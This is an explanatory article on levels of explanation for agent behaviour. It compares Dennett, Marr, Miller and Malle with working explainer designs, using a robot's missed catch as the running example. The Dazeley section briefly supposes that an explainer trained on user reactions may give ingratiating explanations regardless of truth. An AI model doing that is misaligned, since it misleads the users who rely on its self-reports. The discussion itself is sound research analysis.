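# Levels of explanation for agent behaviour, and how to choose the level that answers a user's question

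## What is a level of explanation, and what puts one level above another?

A level of explanation is a vocabulary for explaining behaviour, such as the vocabulary of goals, of plans, of components or of physical causes. Aristotle sorted the possible answers to a why-question into kinds. The schemes that computer scientists cite most often date from the 1970s and early 1980s, when philosophers and cognitive scientists wanted to describe a computer or a brain both as something that solves problems and as a piece of matter. Researchers in explainable AI, who build systems that can explain their decisions to people, later adopted these schemes. Their practical problem is that someone who asks why a machine did something can get several true answers and still not learn what they wanted to know.

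### One missed catch, four answers

Everything that follows uses the same invented example. A user tells a robot to catch a thrown ball, which is in the air for 0.8 seconds. The robot's arm needs 0.6 seconds to reach the point where it can catch the ball, so it has to start moving within 0.2 seconds of the throw. It cannot start until the camera tracker, the software that finds the ball in the camera's images, has locked on. This time dim light blurs the image, and the tracker locks on after 0.35 seconds, which is 0.15 seconds too late. The hand arrives at 0.95 seconds, after the ball has gone.

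The user, who has just watched an arm swing at nothing, asks why the robot did that. An explainer could truthfully give any of these answers:

- The robot was trying to catch the ball (its goal).
- It meant to find the ball first and then move its hand to the meeting point, and it began the move too late to finish it (its plan).
- The camera tracker locked on 0.15 seconds late (a component).
- Dim light blurred the image (a physical cause).

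None of these explanations contradicts another. A visitor who thought the robot was waving at her needs to hear about the goal. That answer doesn't help a technician, who wants to know about the tracker. The user told the robot to catch the ball, so he or she learns nothing from "it was trying to catch the ball".

### Terms

The *explainer* is the person or system that answers a question about an agent's behaviour, and it may be the agent itself. The *user* is the person who asks (some papers write "explainee"). An *assumption* of a why-question is something that must be true for the question to have a direct answer (linguists call this a "presupposition"). For example, "Why did the robot drop the ball?" has no direct answer if the robot never held the ball. Most why-questions also have a *contrast case*, which is what the user expected instead of what happened (some papers call this the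 "foil").

A *reason* is a goal, belief or preference in light of which the agent acted. A *mechanism* is the set of parts and processes, in software, network or body, that produced the behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the reasons in light of which people act can explain their actions and may also justify them. Here, "reason" has only the explanatory sense, so a robot that lunges for a ball beside a glass cabinet has a reason for lunging even if lunging was a bad idea.

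Programs differ in how explicitly they store anything like a reason. A *BDI agent* computes its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so an explainer can look these up. If the ball-catching robot were a BDI agent, its memory might hold a belief about where the ball will pass, a desire to have the ball and an intention to move the hand. A *goal tree* is a diagram in which a goal branches into subgoals and finally into actions. For example, "catch the ball" might branch into finding the ball, moving the hand to the meeting point and closing the fingers. Other agents run on a *policy*, a written or learnt rule for picking an action in each situation. A learnt policy can send the arm to the right place even if no engineer could point to the part of it that stores the goal. Any of these programs can leave a *trace*, a record, in order, of the agent's observations, internal steps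 and actions. For the missed catch, the trace would show the throw at 0 seconds, lock-on and the start of the arm's movement at 0.35, the ball passing at 0.8 and the hand arriving at 0.95.

An *intervention* sets one factor to a chosen value to see what changes. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) adopts the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, which is roughly this: one thing is a cause of another if changing the first would change the second, or at least change how likely its possible outcomes are. If we turn up the light and repeat the throw, and the tracker now locks on within 0.2 seconds and the hand closes on the ball, then the dim light was a cause of the miss. The arm's slowness was equally a cause. An arm that needed 0.45 seconds instead of 0.6 would have caught the ball in the same dim light, since the tracker's 0.35 seconds and the arm's 0.45 add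 up to 0.8. Interventions can therefore identify the factors that mattered, but they identify more of them than anyone wants in an explanation.

An *abstraction* is a coarser model that leaves out some details of a finer one. The sum in the last paragraph is an abstraction because it represents a whole robot with three numbers. A *faithful explanation* cites what actually produced the behaviour, whether or not it sounds plausible. "The ball slipped through its fingers" sounds plausible but is unfaithful, because the fingers were not there.

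### Three schemes

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three "stances" a person could take to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the person works from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature, which Dennett thought would succeed in principle but would be a "pointless and herculean labor". From the *design stance*, the person divides the machine into parts with functions, assumes that each part does its job, and follows the program through. From the *intentional stance*, the person credits the machine with certain goals and information, then works out the most rational move.

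Each step up requires less calculation but adds an assumption. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction also fails if the design is poor, because it assumes that the machine will find the best move. One can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance, and Dennett observed that people mostly keep that stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause, such as a machine that isn't plugged in or has flood water in it. He regarded the choice between stances as pragmatic. The same person may, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. He also thought it didn't matter for prediction whether the computer "really" has beliefs, since someone who prefers to speak of its information store and goal specifications will predict the same move.

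The intentional stance attributes more to the robot than a goal. Dennett noted that when a prediction about a person fails, people revise what they suppose the person knew (he must not have heard) before they doubt that the person is rational. The natural intentional explanation of the miss is therefore that the robot did not see the ball in time, which is true and does not mention the tracker. It is harder to decide which stance explains the late lock-on. If the tracker's designers knew that it slows down in poor light, an engineer could have predicted the delay from the design stance, and the robot missed because the tracker worked as designed but the design was weak. If the designers had promised a lock-on within 0.2 seconds in any light, the tracker malfunctioned.

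In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr described three levels needed to understand a machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The level of *computational theory* explains what the device does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, reordering the goods or splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these four conditions define addition mathematically. The level of *representation and algorithm* explains how the device does it: the register may hold Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The level of *hardware implementation* describes the physical device. The same algorithm can run on different hardware, so a child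 with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register's wires and transistors. Hardware can also be made of unusual materials, and two engineers once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a computer that plays tic-tac-toe.

Marr held that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, so some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them. The afterimage that remains when one looks away from a light bulb is explained mainly by the eye's physical mechanism. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, must include a network of neurons with two stable states, but few people would accept one that left out the drawing's two possible three-dimensional interpretations. Marr also remarked that different algorithms fail in very different ways when conditions push them to their limits. A failure like the robot's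 is therefore especially informative about the algorithm level. Blur, for example, will impair a tracker that looks for sharp outlines but not one that relies on the ball's sound.

Marr's levels do not quite match Dennett's stances one to one. Dennett counted a description in terms of transistors and switches as a design-stance description, so long as each transistor has a function, whereas Marr put the register's transistors under hardware. The number of levels need not be three either. Marr's 1976 paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. The dim light in the robot's room has no obvious place in Marr's scheme, since it belongs to the room and not to the device.

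In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) surveyed social science research on explanation and introduced such schemes to people who design explanations. His main example uses Aristotle's four modes of explanation: *material* (what a thing consists of), *formal* (the form or properties that make it what it is), *efficient* (what brought the change about) and *final* (what it is for). In the example, a person questions a program that classifies pictures of arthropods about image J. The formal explanation for why the animal is a spider and not a beetle is that it has eight legs and beetles have six. The efficient explanation for why the program inferred eight legs and not six is that it counted them, and it highlights them on the picture. The final explanation for why the answer isn't an octopus, which can also have eight legs, is that the program's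 function is only to classify arthropods. A material explanation would refer to the hardware that performs the calculations, but nobody in the dialogue asks about it.

Miller concludes that designers should adopt some model of levels, his or another sensible one, because the right answer depends heavily on the level at which the person asks the question. He does not require every system to answer at every level, and he expects the mix of questions to vary by system. He expects questions about goals to be more common for a robot that plans search-and-rescue missions, with several goals to pursue at once, than for the spider program.

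### Reasons and mere causes

The psychologist Bertram Malle starts from the sentences people use to explain one another's behaviour, whereas Dennett, Marr and Miller start from the system. *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005) argues that people first decide whether a behaviour was intentional, and then explain intentional and unintentional behaviour differently. The evidence for the first step is strong. Across 20 behaviours, ratings of how intentional each one was predicted whether people would cite a reason or a cause, with a correlation of at least .90.

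People explain unintentional behaviour by citing *mere causes*. They explain intentional behaviour in three ways. They can give the agent's *reasons*, or the *causal history of those reasons*, such as the agent's character, upbringing or culture. Or they can take the intention for granted and cite the *enabling factors* that made it succeed, as in "She hit her free throws because she had practiced them all week."

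An explanation's grammar does not show which type it belongs to. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, compare Anne studying all night because she wanted to do well with Anne being nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. The because-clause is the same in both, but in the first it states Anne's reason, since she chose to study in light of that wish. Nobody chooses to be nervous, so in the second the wish is a mere cause. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, similarly separate reasons from their history, using explanations of why Jessie punished her son. "Because she thought that he was the one who broke the window" reports something Jessie could have been thinking when she decided. "Because she is a tyrant" does not, since she surely didn't consider her own tyranny as grounds for punishing him.

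There are rough tests for these distinctions. Malle (2000), in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, a manual for researchers who classify explanations, recommends inserting the words "and that was her reason for choosing to". The result is absurd if the explanation is that a woman's stomach aches because she ate too many cherries. Nobody chooses to have a stomach ache for that reason, so the cherries were only a cause. Another test is to ask "What for?", which makes no sense for unintentional behaviour.

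These tests treat the robot's reach and its miss differently. The reach has a reason, because if we ask what the robot reached out for, we can answer "To catch the ball." Asking what it missed for makes no sense, because the miss has only causes. A user who asks "why did it do that?" may mean either the reach or the miss. The role of the light also depends on the outcome. If the robot caught the ball on a bright day, good light would be an enabling factor of a successful action, whereas on the dim day poor light is a mere cause of a failure. Malle's subjects were explaining people, so applying his types to a robot assumes that the robot has something that can serve as a reason.

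### Four meanings of "higher"

Suppose the user has heard "it tried to catch the ball and missed" and now wants an explanation one level down. At least four different replies would satisfy that request.

In one sense, a lower level is a finer description of the same event. Marr's example is a bottle of gas, which a physicist can describe by temperature and pressure or, in principle, by an enormous set of equations, one for each particle. Both describe the same gas over the same period, so they must agree. A lower-level description of "the robot missed the ball" would give the position of the hand at each instant as the ball flew past. It would not include the dim light, because the dim light is a different event from the miss.

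The dim light does belong in the explanation if "down" means back to an earlier cause. The miss came from the late start, the late start from the late lock-on, the late lock-on from the blur, and the blur from the dim light. Each step leads to a separate event. Miller's survey describes such causal chains and calls the events that have no cause within the chain root causes. It also shows why "go back as far as possible" is useless advice, because the causes of any physical event run back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops without going back that far. The program in the spider dialogue also steps back to an earlier cause when, asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it cites its training data, which existed before anyone showed it image J.

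In a goal tree, each goal sits above its subgoals. Below "catch the ball" is "get the hand to the meeting point before the ball passes", the subgoal the robot failed to achieve. Asking how a goal is to be achieved leads down the tree, and asking why it is pursued leads up. Some robot builders have turned this order into a ladder of intentions. Dennett's mouse, which runs to the cheese and away from the cat, has goals ordered in the same way, because its wish for this cheese falls under a more general desire to eat. The robot adopts the subgoal because it has the goal, so the subgoal is not an earlier cause of the goal, and if anything the causal order is the reverse.

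Finally, "higher" can mean that a whole is above its parts. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (Ellis, 2020) describes such a hierarchy for engineering, with machines above components, components above devices such as transistors, devices above crystals, and three levels of physics at the bottom. In this sense, the camera, the tracker and the arm are below the robot. The arm worked perfectly, so moving down from the robot to one of its parts does not necessarily explain the miss.

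| "Higher" means | One step down in the ball case | How the two are related |
|---|---|---|
| a coarser description | the hand's position at each instant as the ball went by | same event, finer terms |
| a later effect (going down leads to earlier causes) | the arm started too late | two events, one before the other |
| a goal | get the hand to the meeting point in time | end and means |
| a whole | the tracker, the camera, the arm | the lower item is a piece of the higher |

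The meanings are easy to confuse because they coincide in textbook cases. Gas particles are parts of the gas, and a description of them is also a finer description of the gas. In the robot example the meanings don't coincide, and the four answers at the start of this section mix them. The move from goal to plan goes from an end to the means. The move from plan to tracker goes from what the whole robot was doing to the part that one step of the plan depended on. The move from tracker to dim light goes to an earlier cause. The answers seem to follow a single order only because each one happens to be less like a remark about a person than the one before.

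The dim light can be at the bottom or the top, depending on which order is used. As the physical cause, it comes last in the list. In Ellis's hierarchy it is part of the environment, which is the top level because it contains machines and the society that uses them. An explainer told to "start at the top" would begin with the goal under one order and with the state of the room under the other.

Ellis draws a stronger conclusion from his hierarchy, that no level has causal priority and all are equally valid in a causal sense. This claim is contested in the philosophy of physics, and it opposes the view that everything that happens has a complete cause at the lowest level. An explainer needs only the much weaker claim that there are reliable regularities about trackers and about goals, regardless of what the electrons are doing.

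### Level is not length

Adding detail to an answer does not by itself lower its level. "The tracker was late" and "the tracker locked on at 0.35 seconds, when 0.2 was the latest that would do" cite the same fact about the same component, and the second adds numbers. "It was too dark" names a physical cause in only four words. An account of everything the robot was trying to do, including its preference for the right hand and its standing instruction to keep clear of people, could fill a page using only the vocabulary of goals.

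This is consistent with counting a coarser description as a higher one, because a higher-level description also uses a different vocabulary. Temperature, for example, is a separate quantity with its own laws, rather than a rounded-off list of particle positions. Giving the lock-on time to another decimal place keeps the same vocabulary, while replacing it with the brightness of each pixel changes it. The boundary between levels is not always sharp. Dennett allowed several grains of description within the design stance alone, depending on whether the smallest functional parts are strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches, but someone else might call those three levels.

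The confusion causes problems for anyone who designs explanations. If a user has already heard about the goal and wants to know about the tracker, a button marked "more detail" will give them a longer account of the goal.

### Must there be a single ladder?

Pluralists about explanation object to ranking explanations by level, because they think explanations differ in kind and no kind sits above another. Yao distinguishes four kinds in explainable AI: those that expose a model's inner mechanism, those that make an output understandable, those that support stable generalisations about how the model behaves, and those that justify using it in its social setting. Each kind has its own standard of success, and none includes another. Albrecht, Quillien and Lucas (2024) likewise sort explanations into modes in an experiment on how people explain the behaviour of self-driving cars, with 14 driving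 scenarios and 54 participants in the first of its two studies. The modes are mechanistic, teleological (citing a purpose) and counterfactual (saying what would have happened otherwise). These modes are not levels, because a single mode can cover both physical causes and goals. For example, "With more light it would have caught the ball" and "with a different goal it would have let the ball go" are both counterfactual, but only the first concerns a physical cause.

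The classic schemes of Aristotle, Dennett and Marr leave out some explanations. Miller reports that the AI researchers Alex Kass and David Leake have a category for social phenomena, which has no equivalent in any of the three. For example, a city's crime rate can rise through thousands of intentional acts even though no one intended the rise.

The objection does show that levels of explanation don't form a single ranking. The four relations can put the dim light at both the bottom and the top, so they don't combine into one order, and there is no fact about whether "it was trying to catch the ball" is higher or lower than "in light like this the tracker is usually slow". But an explainer who has to choose an answer needs only a *partial order*, which is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. In a partial order, nothing ranks above itself, and if A ranks above B and B ranks above C,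 then A ranks above C. Ancestry is an example. A grandmother comes before her daughter and her daughter's son, but neither of two cousins comes before the other.

Each of the four relations gives such an order on its own. "Catch the ball" stands above "move the hand to the meeting point", which stands above the commands to the individual joints. The dim light comes before the blur, and the blur before the late lock-on. There is no ranking between the goal and the dim light, and the explainer doesn't need one. It must identify which answers are next to the one it has just given, and by which relation, so that a user who asks "but why?" or "but how?" gets an adjacent answer rather than a distant one. Yao's pluralism is compatible with this, since it allows one kind of explanation to depend on another even though neither replaces the other.

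An explainer that accepts this reply must keep track of which of the four relations it is following. If it mixes them in one list, the list can lead in a circle: from the room down to the robot as one of its parts, then from the robot's miss back to its cause, the light in that same room. When the order leaves two answers unranked, it also doesn't help the explainer choose between them. If both the goal and the dim light could answer the user, the explainer can choose only by considering the question and what the user expected to see.

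## How do working systems explain an agent at each level?

An explainer can choose between the robot's goal and the dim light only if it can produce both answers. Researchers have proposed several designs, some of which exist mainly on paper. The ladder of intentions is a general scheme with working methods for its lower rungs. Elena Yan and her co-authors have a prototype that turns an agent's log into explanations at two of the three planned levels. Richard Dazeley and his co-authors describe a conceptual model but did not build it. Maximilian Diehl and Karinne Ramirez-Amaro have a method for giving physical causes, and they tried it on real robots.

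### The ladder of intentions

The simplest explanation of an action is what the agent perceived just before it. The agent's program is also a cause, because a robot with a different program would have responded differently to the same image, and the program itself was caused by something. *Ladder of intentions* (2025), by Victor Gimenez-Abalos, Adrian Tormos and colleagues, sets out one method for tracing these causes upwards in every kind of agent.

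The scheme separates statements from the procedures that use them. The lowest statements, S₁, are percepts (what the agent senses at the moment), along with feedback such as rewards and error messages. A statement that refers to statements at one level belongs at least one level higher. A planning program might contain "going up changes position (x, y) to (x, y+1)", and a program that learns from rewards might contain "going up from position (3, 24) is worth 0.7". An engineer wrote the first and the agent learnt the second, but both belong in S₂ because they refer to a percept and an action. Statements in S₃ are about strategy, such as which goal comes first in a given situation.

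Each rung also has a procedure, Iᵢ, that works on the statements of that rung, Sᵢ. The action itself counts as I₀. The policy, I₁, produces the action from the percepts, S₁, so I₀ = I₁(S₁). A planner or learning rule, I₂, produces the policy from S₂, the agent's information about what its actions lead to, so I₁ = I₂(S₂). The pattern repeats up to a top procedure that the designer fixed.

Very different agents fit this pattern:

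- In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. The estimates are S₂, and I₂ is the rule that turns them into a policy, mostly by picking the action with the highest value. How often the agent should try something else instead is a matter for S₃.
- In a BDI agent, S₂ describes what the available actions do, I₂ is a planner with a goal to work towards, and I₁ is the resulting plan.
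- Voyager is a language-model agent that plays Minecraft by writing its own programs. Its current program is I₁, the code-writing step is I₂, and S₂ includes notes on how to change the code to fix an error.

Gimenez-Abalos and his co-authors treat the statements as the agent's beliefs, and each procedure as the desire behind the procedure below it. A user can therefore ask three questions at any level. The first is what Iᵢ was for, and the answer is Iᵢ₊₁. The second is why Iᵢ seemed like a way to achieve Iᵢ₊₁, and the answer is a few relevant statements from Sᵢ₊₁. The third is where a belief in Sᵢ came from, and the answer is the statements and procedures one level down, which an algorithm compiled into that belief.

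Suppose the user puts these questions to the ball-catching robot. The arm swung to carry out a plan to move the hand to the meeting point, and the purpose of the plan was to catch the ball. The plan relied on the belief that a hand at the meeting point can close on the ball when it arrives. Stating this seemingly obvious belief exposes a flaw that none of the four original answers mentions. By the time the arm started to move, the hand could no longer reach the meeting point before the ball had passed. Either the robot had no statement about how long its arm takes to move, or the planner ignored it. A user who asks "why did it swing at nothing?" may well want to know this.

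A Q-learning agent can answer the same questions, but less informatively. It went up from (3, 24) because going up had the highest value there, 0.7, which came from the rewards that followed earlier visits. That value doesn't show what the agent stood to gain, whereas the planner's explanation at least includes where the agent would end up. Both explanations are at the same level of the ladder, so a user can ask both agents the same question, but the answers won't be equally good.

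Gimenez-Abalos and his co-authors accept that dividing what lies above the policy into levels is arbitrary if nothing there changes while the agent runs. The division is most useful when the agent learns, because an explainer can then trace when each belief or intention began and what caused it.

Going up the ladder leads from means to ends and also from effects to causes, since the robot has its plan because it has the goal. Tracing causes back to the dim light leads the other way, out through the camera and into the room, which the ladder doesn't cover. How close the ladder gets to the light depends on what the designer counts as a percept. If the tracker's output is the percept, the bottom of the ladder is "ball located at 0.35 seconds". If the raw images are the percepts, the tracker becomes one of the algorithms that compile beliefs, and asking where a belief came from leads back to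 the blurred images.

Few methods yet exist for the upper rungs. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), a summary of doctoral research that builds on the ladder, reports that most existing methods address questions about single actions, usually by scoring how important each input was, and that fewer address the policy. For agents whose code is closed, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) developed intention-aware policy graphs, which estimate from observed behaviour how likely an agent is to fulfil a suspected goal. Methods for the third rung, where an agent sets priorities among its goals, are still in progress. Montese's example is a self-driving car that brakes hard while changing lanes because another car cuts in. A third-rung answer would be that the car meant both to change lanes and to stay safe, took the two to be compatible, and put safety first when they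 no longer were. Montese knows of no method that can answer questions about several intentions at once.

### One log, three stories

*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) starts from a log instead of an architecture. Its framework has an implementation level for programmers, a design level for software architects and a domain level for the system's users. At each level, the reader sees a "narrative", a list of events in plain sentences, and can ask why any event happened. The explanation consists of earlier events from the same narrative.

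The example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner and must respect a daily limit. Its program is written in Jason, a language for BDI agents. When the owner asks for a beer, one line in the log records the creation of the goal `has(owner,beer)`, with the state "pending". At the design level, this becomes the adoption of a new goal from the owner. This description omits the reasoning-cycle number and the state, and adds the source of the goal, which the software works out from neighbouring events. At the domain level, the same event becomes a request from the owner for a beer, without the words "goal" and "adopted". No single line of the log records that somebody made a request, so a designer has to write a rule that counts the adoption of this particular goal as one.

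A rule can introduce errors through the content it adds. When the fridge is empty, the robot orders more beer, and once the supermarket has delivered, the program adopts the goal `has(owner,beer)` again. The rule as printed would then add a second request to the domain narrative, although the owner had asked only once. Yan and colleagues label their domain rules incomplete examples. A better rule would check where the goal came from, which the design level can record.

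The three narratives differ more when the robot refuses. The implementation narrative takes twelve lines and includes the selected plan's code and the assembly of the apology. In the shorter design narrative, the robot adopted the goal, had no applicable plan, formed an intention to deal with the failure using a plan called `too_much_beer`, and told the owner. The domain narrative has only the request, the check against the daily limit and the refusal. If the owner asks why the robot refused, the answer is the daily limit. An architect who asks why the robot sent the message learns that an intention had to manage a failed goal, but has to infer the rest from the plan's name, which in the prototype's actual output is the uninformative `p__3`.

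In the last line of the implementation narrative, Jason removes the goal "because the goal is achieved", although the owner got no beer. Jason counts a goal as achieved when a plan for it runs to the end, and here that plan was the apology. Yan and colleagues' mapping rules turn such a line into "goal achieved" at the design level. Applying the rules literally would therefore produce a report of success, which would contradict the design narrative that Yan and colleagues wrote by hand.

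The program also has a bug that the upper-level explanations don't show. The robot apologises that it may not serve more than 10 beers a day, but its code makes it refuse only if it has already served more than 10, so the owner gets an eleventh. "Because of the daily limit" is still the right domain-level answer to why the robot refused, but explaining why it didn't refuse one beer earlier requires the code.

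Formally, each level is a triple, Lᵢ = ⟨Eᵢ, bᵢ, ρᵢ⟩. Eᵢ is the set of events that can occur at that level. The function bᵢ links each event to the events one level down that justify it. Every event above the bottom level must have at least one such link. The function ρᵢ links each event to the events at its own level that explain it. Explanations never cross levels, so an owner who asks about a refusal never has to read about plans.

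Yan and colleagues also require the levels to agree. If one design event explains another, every logged event underlying the first must help explain every logged event underlying the second. Their definitions don't meet this requirement. At the design level, forming an intention explains the robot's action, and that intention is based partly on the logged event "plan selected". Selecting the plan should therefore help explain the action at the implementation level too, but their function for that level only ever cites the creation of a goal. They present the function as a simple example, and a richer one could meet the requirement. Until then, a programmer and an architect who ask about the same action may get inconsistent explanations.

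To test whether the narratives help with debugging, Yan and colleagues planted two bugs. In the first, the robot reaches for a beer without opening the fridge. The ordinary console output shows a failure but no reason for it. The narrative also shows that the robot gave up the goal because the action `get(beer)` failed, which narrows the search but doesn't mention the closed door. In the second, the program leaves out the line that records a delivery, and the robot orders five more beers instead of serving one. The narrative is much more useful here because it shows that the robot chose a plan that applies only when there is no beer in the fridge, which makes the missing belief easy to spot.

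The log can reveal a missing belief because that fault is inside the agent, whereas a closed fridge is in the world. Yan and colleagues leave the causes of failed actions out of the framework, partly because the agent may not have that information.

The missed catch is even harder to explain because no action failed. The arm moved exactly as the program commanded, but too late. The beer plan ends by testing whether the owner has the beer, and the catching plan would need a similar test of whether the ball is in the hand. Otherwise, the log would record a successful catch. Even with that test, a design-level explanation could trace the missed catch to the intention that failed, but not explain why it failed.

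The prototype works on saved logs, after the agent has finished running. It doesn't answer questions about why something did *not* happen, and Yan and colleagues had not yet tested it with users. The domain level exists only as a worked example. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, the conference summary by Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), still lists that level as future work and also proposes extending the framework to agents built on language models.

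### Reactions, motives and other minds

In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021), a higher-level explanation is one that involves more layers of mind. This sense of "higher" differs from those based on finer description, earlier causes, goals or parts, and the levels come from research on animal behaviour. A vervet monkey that sees a snake and raises the alarm may simply be reacting. A monkey that climbs towards a patch of colour because it wants sweet fruit has a desire. A monkey that sees a zookeeper with a bucket and concludes that the keeper means to feed it has, on one interpretation, a belief about somebody else's intention.

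They apply this to a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian who is pushing a bicycle across the road. Someone asks the car why it didn't give way, and there are four possible answers:

| Level | What the explanation cites | The car's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive (zero-order) | the agent's reaction to its immediate inputs | it did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle |
| Disposition (first-order) | the agent's own goals, beliefs and memories | it wanted to stay in the right lane because its exit was near |
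| Social (second-order) | the agent's beliefs about what others have in mind | it believed that the person was giving way |
| Cultural (Nth-order) | what the agent takes others to expect of it | it had right of way and believed the person would expect it to continue |

The cultural level goes one layer beyond the social level by including what an agent thinks others expect it to do. When two people walk towards each other in a shopping centre, both step aside, and each relies on the other to expect it. According to Dazeley and colleagues, Australians step to the left and Americans to the right, so a visitor can correctly predict that the other person will try to avoid a collision and still cause one by stepping to the wrong side.

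Most explainable AI methods in 2021 were reactive, such as those that highlight the part of an image a classifier relied on. The disposition level was best developed for BDI agents, which can report that they opened a door because they believed someone was outside. The ball-catching robot has only one goal, which the user chose, and Dazeley and colleagues point out that a disposition adds little in such cases.

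Explanations at the social level were rare, although many systems predict what pedestrians will do. A method that shows why the car predicted that the pedestrian would stop gives only a reactive explanation of the predictor. A social explanation has to show how that prediction changed what the car did. The catching robot has no model of the person who threw the ball, so it cannot explain its behaviour at the social or cultural level.

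Dazeley and colleagues base their example on an accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018 (they give the year as 2017). They don't claim that any of their four answers explains the accident, and those answers differ in kind from the preliminary findings they cite in a footnote. According to those findings, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact. Its software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard, but emergency braking was not enabled, to prevent erratic driving.

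That fact is hard to place on their scale. They count settings as part of an agent's motivation, so it could pass as a disposition, but "the car preferred not to brake" would badly misdescribe a decision that people made about its software. They acknowledge elsewhere that the true answer may be a mechanical fault or a wrong setting. These are among the most important answers for an accident investigator, but they don't fit naturally into any of the levels.

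Dazeley and colleagues place "meta" or reflective explanation alongside the four levels. It describes how the system produced or selected the explanation it gave. If the car's explanation is that it believed the pedestrian was giving way, a reflective explanation would describe how it reached that prediction and why it gave that explanation over the others. They want this because a system that learns from users' reactions may learn to give explanations that satisfy people, whether or not they are true. Even an honest explanation can mislead by leaving things out for brevity.

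Dazeley and colleagues argue that a reflective explanation would be accurate because it has no connection to the agent's learning and rewards. But they assume this separation in their definition. If the same trained system produces both an explanation and the account of how it produced that explanation, the account can be just as ingratiating as the explanation. The argument works only for systems whose builders keep the two apart, and Dazeley and colleagues themselves doubt that companies with something to hide would do so.

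### Why the cube fell off

All three designs explain little when a robot makes a sensible decision but the action still fails. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why Did I Fail?*, studied such failures in two simple tasks, stacking one 5 cm cube on another and dropping a ball into a plate, a bowl or a glass.

The researchers first list the variables that might matter. For the cubes, these were the upper cube's offset from centre in two directions, the height from which the gripper released it, and the colours of both cubes. They then simulated 20,000 attempts with random values for these variables and recorded whether the upper cube stayed on. Because the offset was random, a link between offset and success can't be due to a hidden factor that affects both.

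An algorithm learnt a causal Bayesian network from these results. Such a network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its direct causes. The learnt network had arrows to success from both offsets and the release height, but none from the colours. When the cube was more than 1.8 cm off-centre, it had little chance of staying on from any height.

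When a real attempt fails, the program searches for the nearest combination of values with a predicted chance of success above 80%, changing one variable at a time. The explanation is the difference between that combination and what happened, for example that the robot released the cube too high and too far to the right. In one case the cube was between 0.6 and 1.8 cm off-centre and between 4.5 and 5.9 cm up. According to the model, either a more central position or a slightly lower release would have been enough, and the program reports whichever its search reaches first.

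The missed catch has the same structure, with an earlier lock-on and a faster arm as the two remedies. Given a simulator and a few thousand throws, this method could find both, but its explanation would not include the dim light. The program predicts success from the direct causes of the outcome, and the light affects the catch only by delaying the tracker, so more light doesn't change the prediction when the lock-on time is held fixed. The ball-dropping network contains a similar chain. The type of container affects success only through the container's height and size, so an explanation would mention the size but not that the container is a glass.

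That second network needed 800,000 simulated drops. It predicted success in 69% of drops into bowls, 59% into plates and 25% into glasses. The algorithm also found four links among the container's properties but not their directions, so the researchers set those by hand. They also choose the variables, so the method relies on people who already understand the task fairly well. An explanation could not include brightness or lock-on time if nobody had listed them as variables, however many throws were simulated.

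Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro checked the simulator against reality with 180 stacking attempts on each of two robots, five at each of 36 positions. The agreement between predicted and real chances of success was 71% for one robot and 69% for the other, and 72% for dropping a tennis ball into real containers. These figures don't measure how often the program explained a failure correctly. The researchers present six examples of its explanations but no score for them.

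The mismatch could affect the explanations. For the cubes, the gap was largest at greater heights, where real stacks failed more often than simulated ones. In the case with two remedies, the model implies that a central release from about 5 cm would have worked. If that is too optimistic, the program may give the sideways offset as the cause of a failure that the height would have produced anyway.

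A follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), uses the learnt model before the robot acts. The model predicts whether the next action will succeed, and if success looks unlikely, the robot searches for a correction. This also covers failures caused by an earlier action. A catching robot with such a model could have predicted at 0.35 seconds that its swing would miss.

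### What each design needs, and what it leaves out

The designs ask for different kinds of access to the agent, and that largely determines which answers they can give.

| Design | What it needs | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder of intentions | the agent's procedures and beliefs, or observed behaviour and a list of suspected goals | causes in the world before the percepts; so far, priorities among goals |
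| Levels built from a BDI log | a log of every reasoning step, and mapping rules for each level | causes of failed actions; why something did not happen; in the prototype, the domain level |
| Reactive to cultural levels | separate models of perception, of the agent's motives and of other people | faults and settings; other minds, if the agent has no model of them |
| Causal model from simulation | a simulator, a list of variables and a definition of success | goals and plans; any variable missing from the list |

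Source code is the hardest requirement to meet, and outsiders won't have it for many commercial agents. Logs are easier to get if the developer planned for them, as Yan and colleagues did by extending the Jason interpreter to record events automatically. Watching from outside requires the least cooperation, but an observer of the missed catch would see only that the arm started late. They couldn't see the tracker, and they would still have to guess which goals to test for. A simulator needs no access to the robot's reasoning, so it can't be used to explain the robot's reasons.

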